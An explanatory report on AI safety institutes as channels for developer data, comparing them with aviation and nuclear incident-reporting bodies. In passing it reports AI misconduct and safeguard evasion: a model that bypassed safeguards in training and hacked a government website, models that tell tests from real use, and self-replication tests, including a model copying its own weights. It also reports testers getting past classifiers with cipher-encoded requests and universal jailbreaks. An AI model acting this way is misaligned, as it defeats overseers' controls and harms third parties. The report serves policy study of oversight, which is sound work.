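# AI safety institutes as channels for industry data, and how regulatory and voluntary relationships with developers differ

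## What AI safety institutes are, and what developers know that assessors do not

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, and by mid-2026 nine countries and the European Union belonged to an international network of such bodies. Several now have "security" or "standards" in their names. Most institutes are advisory. They can ask a company for information, test its models if it agrees, and publish what they find, but they cannot compel an answer or punish a refusal. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, can do both. These powers matter because the companies that build the most capable models hold most of the information about them, while the scientists who assess AI risks for governments work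 largely from published material.

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model built by the American company Anthropic, illustrates the gap between what developers and outside assessors know. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's own infrastructure. In testing, they found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic set this out in a technical document, the *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Most outside scientists could then read about the model but not try it, because Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic did give the model to some outside testers, including government organisations, and used their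 results in its own risk assessment.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of gap an information asymmetry in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review written for policymakers. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders cannot close the gap by repeating the work, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

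### The data at stake

The first kind of information developers hold is evaluation results, which are the scores and findings from tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers publish many of these when they release a model, but fewer are available for models that only staff use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report how such models score on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two public tests relevant to automating AI research, at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

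Access to the model itself lets an assessor run new tests instead of reading the results of old ones. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper about what parties to AI disputes can obtain from each other, distinguishes access to a model's outputs, access through a programming interface, and access to some or all of the weights and activations (the numbers that make up the model and those it computes as it runs). It also matters whether the safeguards are on. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), both broke into a simulated, well-defended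 company network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Still, a scientist with only the public versions would have learned more about the safeguards than about the models' underlying capability.

Documentation of safeguards covers how a developer filters, monitors and restricts a model, and how hard it has tried to defeat those safeguards itself. Besides documents, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found ways to get requests past the safeguards by writing them in cipher. They also found "universal jailbreaks", techniques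 that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

Usage statistics describe how people use a model after release and how the company's own staff use it before then. Bengio and colleagues give the example of researchers who want to know how AI companions affect people's autonomy but have little access to real conversations. Inside the company, an informative statistic would be the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

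Incident records describe what went wrong or nearly did. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harms from deployed systems, leaving out near misses and vulnerabilities. Incidents can also happen before deployment. In September 2026 the public learned that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, as AFP noted in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

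Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A rival can infer a new training run from figures on how a company divides its computing power, and a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. They concede that this cannot remove the worry that a regulator may dislike what it reads.

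### How the institutes arose

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI safety institutes as publicly funded research institutions that do technical research, issue guidance, and work with companies to test models before release. The British and American governments launched theirs around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, and Canada and South Korea then announced plans for their own. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the US commerce secretary launched a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November.

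Some of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. The American institute became CAISI, and the British one became the AI Security Institute. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name its members confirmed in San Diego, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten network members that CSIS counted in 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

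Few of these bodies have regulatory authority, meaning the legal power to require information or conduct and to penalise refusal. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who found that the first institutes (the British, American and Japanese) were governmental, technical and focused on safety, with very little power to regulate. They left the EU AI Office out of that group because its mandate was much broader and stronger. They also noted that an advisory institute needs good relations with AI companies to get access to their models, and that critics fear this closeness will undermine its independence.

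UK AISI has kept to the advisory role even as its standing has grown. It is a directorate of a government department, and in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". (The same post names as a partner a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently CAISI under a newer name.)

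### Five ways to obtain the data

A public body can get hold of a developer's data in five ways. They run here from the least compulsion to the most.

1. Reading what developers publish. System cards, safety policies and research papers are open to everyone, including scientific assessors with no official standing. The developer chooses what to include and when to publish it, so the data are selective.

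2. Agreement with the company. An institute and a developer settle terms for testing, often with pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. That count comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a notice from the standards agency that houses CAISI. The company can narrow, delay or end such access, and so can pressure from another government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount how the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days.

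3. A standing duty to report. The law names events or dates, and the developer must report without waiting for a question. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) compares two American state laws: California's SB 53 allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Both also call for confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer writes the summary, and a quarterly one can be months behind events.

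4. A formal request backed by penalties. The authority puts questions to a particular company, which risks a sanction if it does not answer. The AI Act gives the EU AI Office this power. A reply covers only what the authority knew to ask about, and it is still the company's own account.

5. Inspection of the model. The authority uses legal power to get the model and tests it, or has experts do so. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, credits the EU AI Office with legal guarantees of comprehensive access that other jurisdictions do not always have. A test examines one version at one time, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can hide dangerous capabilities.

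Legal compulsion does not necessarily produce better data than voluntary agreements. CAISI relies on agreements, yet developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements support testing in classified settings. California's SB 53 is binding, but it yields only a summary about developers' internal use of their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what developers should disclose about the models they run internally.

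Legal power over internal models has a second weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes regulators as unable to find out independently which systems exist inside a company, what those systems can do and how staff use them. A regulator cannot ask about or inspect a model it has never heard of, so it depends on some earlier disclosure, whether the developer volunteered it or a reporting law required it.

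### Getting the data, checking them and passing them on

To supply scientific assessors with industry data, an institute must get the data, be able to check them, and be allowed to pass them on. Success at one of these steps is only weak evidence that it will succeed at the next.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, finds that independent assessors often lack the access they need to judge risk, and predicts that non-public information will become more important. Developers may run certain dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers, and tests of public products will miss both. Developers' promises to share information with governments can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy at 50% for sharing information with governments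 and industry peers, because the policy relied on words such as "may" and "aim to".

Assessors need more than a copy of a company's results to check them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, who works for the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, which he could hardly have found from a written description of the system. This work needs skilled people and money, and governments differ widely in how much they have of both. Britain announced another £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, but according to the essay on the OECD site, not every country can afford the expertise to evaluate the latest systems.

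An institute may also hold good evidence that it does not have permission to share, or cannot share soon. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, says that the findings were published about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and that the prime minister had seen them earlier. Two weeks is quick for scientific publishing, but less so for an assessor who wants to advise on whether the release was wise.

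Some of what an institute learns should probably never reach a public report. Canada's institute, in guidance that the AI Security Institute summarised in July 2026, argues for maximum transparency about how evaluators test but would withhold sensitive datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, along with insights into how to break safeguards. Kolt and colleagues would share details of current and upcoming training runs only with governments, but would share information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. They admit that these two categories overlap, and that it is unclear who should receive, for instance, an account of a new alignment technique (a method for making a model behave as intended). Sharing information across borders is also difficult, because a finding about a model's capabilities can be both a trade secret and a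 matter of national security. One proposed remedy is a trusted intermediary that receives confidential company data and passes on a filtered, aggregated or anonymised version.

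## The International AI Safety Report and the proposal to supply it through institutes

The International AI Safety Report reviews the science on risks from advanced AI. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers synthesise existing research and run no experiments of their own, so their conclusions depend heavily on which evidence the report's rules allow.

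For the first edition, those rules excluded anything that developers had not published. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a process that relied solely on high-quality published sources and had no mechanism for using proprietary or classified data. The report's writers did accept some published work that had not been peer reviewed, because important AI research often appears outside journals, and this let them include newer findings.

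The restriction has some merit, because readers can check a published source but have to take a confidential figure on trust. Pouget and colleagues warned that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could influence what companies choose to share. They still thought that an assessment of the most advanced systems needed company data to stay current.

### The 2024 proposal

The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024. Most of it concerns who should write international assessments of AI. Its 24 authors, who did not all endorse every point, recommend two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years with governments closely involved, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Independent scientists would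 write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. The paper only sketches the idea of a channel for company data, in a few paragraphs.

The data could include model evaluation results, anonymised data on what models can do, deployment statistics, and observed impacts. Pouget and colleagues add descriptive material of the kind developers voluntarily report under the G7's Hiroshima framework. Any body that writes an assessment could try to get this information from companies on its own, but Pouget and colleagues prefer a single established mechanism because it would spread the data more widely and make companies share it more consistently.

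A trusted intermediary would operate this mechanism. If five developers gave it their internal scores on a test of hacking ability, for example, it could filter out sensitive details and publish only the range of scores and how that range changed over a year, without revealing whose model scored highest. Pouget and colleagues say it is crucial to set guidelines for how the intermediary will use the information, because companies will not trust it otherwise.

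Removing names may do little to hide developers' identities, because few companies build frontier models. A figure about the most capable system identifies its developer even without a name. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers can also sometimes identify a developer from the evaluations it ran.

Pouget and colleagues mention that one workshop participant saw meaningful interest from industry, but this is thin evidence that companies would supply accurate data, because the workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous. They also point to two incentives from earlier proposals: a reporting requirement and a safe harbour (a legal promise not to punish a company for what it discloses in good faith, within stated limits). Both normally need legislation or a regulator behind them. Even a voluntary intermediary would depend on another body's legal authority, because an advisory institute can promise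 confidentiality but cannot stop a court or another agency from acting on what comes out.

The intermediary could be a public body or a non-profit coalition of companies. The next section describes one of each, in aviation and nuclear power. Pouget and colleagues thought that AI safety institutes appeared "well-placed to play a role". They gave no reasons there, but their comparison of possible hosts for the annual report suggests some. They noted that the British and American institutes had attracted strong technical staff, and they expected institutes to have close connections to industry. They were less sure that the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, could deal with companies from as strong a position.

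The same comparison lists the institutes' weaknesses. They were young, varied widely in resources and mandate, and remained subject to domestic politics. Their network was a small group of mostly wealthy, friendly countries that did not include China. Pouget and colleagues rated the network weak on global inclusion as a host. That weakness would also matter if the network acted as an intermediary, because scientists outside it would have to accept a summary whose basis they could not inspect.

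Pouget and colleagues also caution, in brackets, that institutes with regulatory authority, such as the EU AI Office, may have different relationships with industry. They do not say how, and they state that their paper does not explore the subject in more detail. A developer may be more guarded with a body that can fine it, or it may tell that body things it would keep from a purely advisory institute, because it could be penalised for refusing to answer.

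### Reporting directly to governments and experts

In the same year, Kolt and colleagues worked out the reporting side in much more detail. Some of them did the work at Google DeepMind, so the scheme reflects at least some thinking inside a developer. In their cybersecurity examples, only governments would see the list of training datasets, the names of cloud providers and the locations of the data centres used for training. Developers would share other information with governments, one another, and independent experts in academia and civil society. This would include the results of penetration tests, full reports on any theft or leak of model weights, and evidence that a model can find software vulnerabilities or replicate itself.

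Kolt and colleagues' proposal differs from the Carnegie and Oxford proposal in how scientists get their information. Pouget and colleagues would have an intermediary publish a filtered version for the whole scientific community. Kolt and colleagues would have developers give nearly all their risk information directly to a selected group of experts, who would advise governments on what else developers should report. The experts would need a relevant specialism, the habit of looking for weaknesses, and very good information security. They would know far more than the readers of a public summary but could presumably publish much less of what they know, so the filtered public version is more useful for an assessment that has to cite its evidence.

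The two papers also differ on what a government recipient should have. Kolt and colleagues look for information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond with policy. They name the British and American institutes among the key recipients, although an advisory institute lacks at least the legal authority. They also accept that different reports could go to different agencies. A cybersecurity agency might be the best place for reports about hacking, and a biosecurity agency for reports about pathogens.

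To encourage companies to take part voluntarily, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers receive other developers' reports only if they contribute their own. Companies might also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. Outside experts and rival developers could receive anonymised versions of damaging reports, while governments with adequate security would see the names.

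Only the regulator-run version of the scheme includes safe harbours and sanctions for misreporting. Under the voluntary version, a company that submitted a misleading report would risk its deposit and its standing with the other participants, but no legal penalty. Kolt and colleagues also see a danger in compulsion, because a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If so, a regulator could receive every result it was owed and still know less than an adviser would, because the company had tested less rigorously.

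### What the second edition used

The second edition appeared about a year and a half after these proposals, with its rule on evidence almost unchanged. Bengio and colleagues drew on material published before December 2025. They list several changes from the first edition, including a narrower focus on emerging risks, forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios made with the OECD, but they do not list a channel for confidential company data.

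In several places, the International AI Safety Report describes gaps in its evidence. Data on how AI might help with biological and chemical weapons are often classified, particularly where states are involved. Developers and researchers report their tests in this field in varying detail, or withhold the results because they are sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had jointly funded a study of how much AI helps novices with biological tasks, but had not reported the results. An intermediary might have obtained an early summary of that study, but it could have done less about the classified material, because classification rules would bind a government institute as much as anyone else.

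UK AISI was closely involved in organising the report, but Bengio and the independent writing team controlled the text. UK AISI shared the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and supplied nine of the fourteen people named there. Pouget and colleagues had called UK AISI's knowledge a significant boon to the first edition. If someone in the secretariat knew of an unpublished test result, however, the rule on evidence kept it out of the text. At most, that person could use it to point the writers to a published source they had missed.

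The report lists eighteen industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A consolidated draft went to representatives of industry and civil society, the senior advisers, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. Reviewing gave developers a chance to correct mistakes about their own systems and to argue against passages they disliked, but it did not oblige them to release anything. No Chinese developer was among the reviewers, although the report includes several Chinese models in its examples of language systems.

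A good deal of company information reached the report anyway. The table below lists the sources of the data behind some of its statements.

| Subject in the 2026 edition | Who held or produced the data | How the data reached the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that approach or exceed experts' on several tests resembling tasks in biological and chemical weapons development | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The companies' publications of 2025 |
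| Signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI | A report by the company |
| An intrusion in which an attacker's use of AI automated 80–90% of the effort | The developer of the AI models | A public account in November 2025 |
| Performance of two models on tasks relevant to copying themselves | UK AISI | The institute's publication of 2025 |
| Effect of AI help on novices attempting biological tasks | Frontier Model Forum | Results still unreported |

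The first three rows cover evaluation results, usage statistics and an incident, which are much the same kinds of data that Pouget and colleagues wanted institutes to pass on. The companies chose to publish this data themselves, so assessors can get some information without an intermediary. But voluntary publication also let OpenAI decide what counts as heightened attachment and when to publish the figure, and the report has no comparable figure from another company. An intermediary that asked every developer the same question would have helped here.

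A company's own tests may also miss something. Bengio and colleagues note that third parties have reportedly found greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment testing had measured, by adding scaffolding, which is extra software that helps a model carry out a task. Passing on the company's scores more efficiently would not have revealed this, because someone outside the company had to run the model. Besides passing on company data, an institute can contribute to a scientific assessment by running such tests itself.

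### One finding, from the model to the report

The row on self-copying shows an institute doing this. Self-copying, technically called autonomous replication, is an AI system's ability to create or maintain copies of itself. It affects whether people could lose control of AI, because a system that can move to new hardware is harder to shut down.

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks relevant to autonomous replication, and published its work in 2025. Bengio and colleagues present the results in a chart. According to the caption, the models performed well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, while their performance on other tasks varied more. In the accompanying text, Bengio and colleagues write that current models "cannot reliably complete key steps required for self-replication", and give the example of identity checks for renting cloud computing.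 They cite both the chart and another study for this claim.

The report was the right place for the finding, because an independent government body had tested two competing companies' models on the same kind of dangerous ability, and the results went to readers in dozens of countries. But the report's sentence about the finding left out several details of the test.

The text refers to "current models", but the chart shows older ones. The report's list of language systems includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, later models from the same two companies. The other study may cover newer systems, but readers can't tell from the sentence which models "current" refers to.

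The mixed pattern has also gone. Someone who read only the text would learn that models fail at key steps, and would miss that UK AISI found them good at most of what it takes to obtain computing power, or at least at the tasks it set under that heading. The identity checks in the text seem to belong to the same heading. Perhaps they were the exception, or perhaps the example comes from the other study. The difference matters to anyone judging how close models are to the full ability, because a single remaining obstacle is less reassuring than a general weakness. (The next sentence in the report does supply a counterweight: in at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers.)

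Neither the sentence nor the caption gives the terms on which UK AISI had access to the models. Later work by the institute shows why those terms can matter. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tested whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI could read the full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. Comparing the two companies' models without mentioning this difference would make the evidence look more comparable than it was.

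Most of these losses come from compression and have little to do with company secrecy. UK AISI had already published its paper, so the International AI Safety Report could have named the models and mentioned the mixed results. Better access for the institute would not have fixed the sentence. It is harder to judge what secrecy may have removed, because outsiders cannot see what UK AISI learned about the two models and left out of its paper.

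The other loss is time, although the December cut-off was only two months before publication, which is fast for a review by more than 100 experts. The report came out too early to cover the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using the month it was published. The report had stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. An annual report cannot keep up with changes like these, however good its sources, but an intermediary that published between editions might do better.

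### The network, the OECD and the UN

The international network of institutes could in principle serve as a shared channel, with one institute testing a model and the others learning the result. The network was meant to coordinate evaluations across countries, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of current AI governance, says that the United States has withdrawn from its commitments to joint testing and that the network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". This is a second-hand judgement, and the United States was still listed as a member in 2026, though a country could remain a member without taking part in joint testing.

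The network's 2026 publications cited in the previous section cover evaluation practice and open problems in measurement. They have some value for scientific assessors, who need to know whether two institutes' scores are comparable, but they do not give assessors developers' data. Even after a joint exercise, an institute would probably need the company's consent to pass on a confidential result, and its own government's consent if the finding touches on national security.

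The same paper is more favourable about what UK AISI publishes itself, crediting its evaluation reports, its open-source testing platform Inspect and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* with providing more transparency than any voluntary regime. It also argues that some capabilities described in the trends report now exceed the evaluators' expertise. An intermediary in that position could still forward a company's results, but would struggle to tell whether they were right.

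The OECD offers a different kind of channel through the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, under which companies describe how they follow the code. The OECD was piloting the framework when Pouget and colleagues wrote. They rated it the most competent of their three candidates to host the annual report, citing its record of regular expert reports and its experience with AI. A common framework also provides some of the consistency they wanted, because readers can compare companies' accounts of the same practice. But these accounts are qualitative and voluntary, so a company can explain in full how it tests for dangerous capabilities without reporting what the tests found. The framework is therefore more useful for describing the industry's safety practices than for finding out what a particular model can do.

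The UN now has its own scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose *Preliminary Report*, issued in July 2026, assesses AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the second edition of their report partly to complement the panel's work. This division matches, at least in scope, the one Pouget and colleagues had recommended, with a broad report from the UN and a technical one on advanced AI from independent scientists. For Pouget and colleagues, the UN, like the other bodies they considered, could build working relationships with industry or use what an intermediary published. They did not suggest giving it any power to demand data from companies.

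Older scientific bodies offer little guidance on getting data from companies. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed literature. The UN committee that studies radiation gets data from governments, which also review its drafts but don't have to approve them. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the IPCC and similar bodies rely mostly on public and academic research, while an assessment of AI has to find a productive way to include industry. Governments can supply radiation measurements because they often take them or can order others to. A few companies hold the equivalent measurements for frontier AI.

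The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) considers leaving most of the data collection and analysis to national governments. The UN would write a common monitoring framework, collate governments' replies, and ask them further questions or request more data where necessary. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks in this way, and the UN agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy use national self-assessments. This would cost the UN less than doing the work itself.

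It would also depend on the institutes, because a government can report only what it has been able to learn. Pouget and colleagues expected most countries to have no institute for the foreseeable future. The panel's requests would go to every member state, but only the few governments whose institutes or regulators deal with the leading developers could give useful answers about frontier models, and only as far as their agreements and secrecy rules allowed.

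## Aviation and nuclear power: why some industries report to a body that is not the regulator

An American pilot who makes a dangerous mistake can report it to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, instead of to the regulator that could suspend the pilot's licence. NASA removes the names and publishes lessons for other crews. Nuclear plant operators invite staff from other companies to inspect their plants, and keep the findings confidential. These arrangements are the closest working models for the intermediary that Pouget and colleagues proposed for AI in 2024. NASA is a public body, while the nuclear operators run their own non-profit organisations. Both industries also have regulators with strong powers.

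### How NASA came to receive the reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

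The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It offered to waive penalties for people who promptly reported an incident, unless the incident involved a crime, an accident or serious misconduct. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces some of this distrust to an earlier FAA study of near mid-air collisions. People who had helped with the study believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data.

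The FAA therefore asked NASA to take over. NASA could not fine anyone or suspend a licence, and its researchers wanted data on human error. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a paper on those first months. By 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected. Eisenbraun says reports initially increased about tenfold from the earlier programme. A tenfold increase is inconsistent with AOPA's figure of zero for that programme, but on either account the FAA had received far fewer reports than NASA did.

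NASA's independence probably explains much of the rise in reporting, since the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975. But the FAA made other changes at the same time. After negotiating with the main aviation organisations, it agreed to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the data, and the organisations then recommended the system to their members. Protection from punishment seems to have mattered too. In a near-miss programme that ran from 1968 to 1971, the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year and then received so few reports that it ended the programme.

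### From a report to a warning

Anyone can report to ASRS, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators. They describe what happened in their own words. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe the steps that follow.

1. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.
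2. If the report points to an urgent hazard, NASA sends a warning, without names, to whoever can fix the problem.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
4. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and sends it back as proof of filing. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, add selected reports to a public database, and destroy the originals.

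Eisenbraun describes an early case in which air traffic control at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night, then directed him over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

NASA could not have changed the procedures itself. It relies on the FAA, airports and others to act on its warnings, and they do not always reply. In the first quarter, NASA sent 130 bulletins and received replies to 108.

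### What the reporter gets in return

Reynard, then director of ASRS, distinguished two kinds of protection in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Use immunity prevents the FAA from using a report as evidence. Transactional immunity spares the reporter a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, such as from a controller who saw it. Reynard thought that use immunity was essential, but that a reporting system could conceivably start without transactional immunity.

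Under the current rules, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

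The FAA can still record a violation, which would cost the person this protection for the next five years.

The original waiver was broader. If anyone reported an incident in time, the FAA generally could not discipline anybody involved in it. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the waiver. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they came close to a violation. Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified.

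The aviation organisations objected, as did John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA. Burton found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. Under a compromise between the two sides, the waiver survived but covered only the person who filed the report, and only if that person had no earlier violation on record. The FAA later relaxed the condition on earlier violations to the five-year rule. Reynard believed the broader waiver would eventually have brought down the programme. Reports kept coming under the narrower one, so it seems that a safe harbour can have fairly strict limits and still attract people.

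ASRS differs from the proposals for AI because its reports come mainly from individuals. NASA removes the airline's name from them as well as the pilot's, but an AI developer that reported a dangerous capability would be reporting on its own product and would be harder to keep anonymous. The closest equivalent of ASRS in AI would be a channel for developers' employees. Aviation manufacturers can also choose to disclose apparent violations directly to the FAA, under its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016).

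### Why the reports cannot give accident rates

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally gets over 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Despite their number, the reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, because people choose whether to submit them.

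Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and recovered to 106,087 by 2023. NASA took the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more flights or more hazards would also produce more reports.

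The mix of reporters has changed even more. Controllers sent 44.5% of the reports that NASA analysed in the late 1970s, but only 3% in February 2026. They have since gained their own reporting programme, with its own protections, so they have less reason to write to NASA. The drop therefore does not mean that air traffic control now causes few problems.

The reports' contents also need caution because NASA does not verify them, according to a notice on its *ASRS Database Online*. For example, the FAA says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. It advises against using ASRS reports to work out distributions or trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards that deserve further study.

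Voluntary reports about AI would have the same limitation. Fifty accounts of AI agents evading their restrictions could show scientific assessors how such failures happen. To estimate how often they happen, assessors would also need to know how many agents were running, for how long, and how many failures went unreported. Developers have the first two figures, but an intermediary would have to ask for them separately.

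### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators from around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Both groups of founders had a commercial motive as well as a concern for safety, because a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public and governments against all of them.

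Both organisations run peer reviews. A team that includes experienced staff from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work, interviewing them, and comparing what it sees with the industry's standards. It then reports to the plant's managers in confidence. INPO also grades American plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A poor review can therefore cost a company money, even though INPO has no legal power over it.

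The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), inspects plants itself and publishes most of the results. Under an agreement with INPO, NRC staff can read INPO's plant evaluations but generally do not keep copies. Members of the public could request any copies the NRC kept. Operators must still report to the NRC whatever the law requires, even if they have already told INPO.

Critics object that people who live near a plant cannot read what may be the frankest assessment of it. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued for access to safety reports that INPO had given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material publicly. The industry replies that operators would tell reviewers less if the reports were public, and that anyone can still read the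 NRC's findings.

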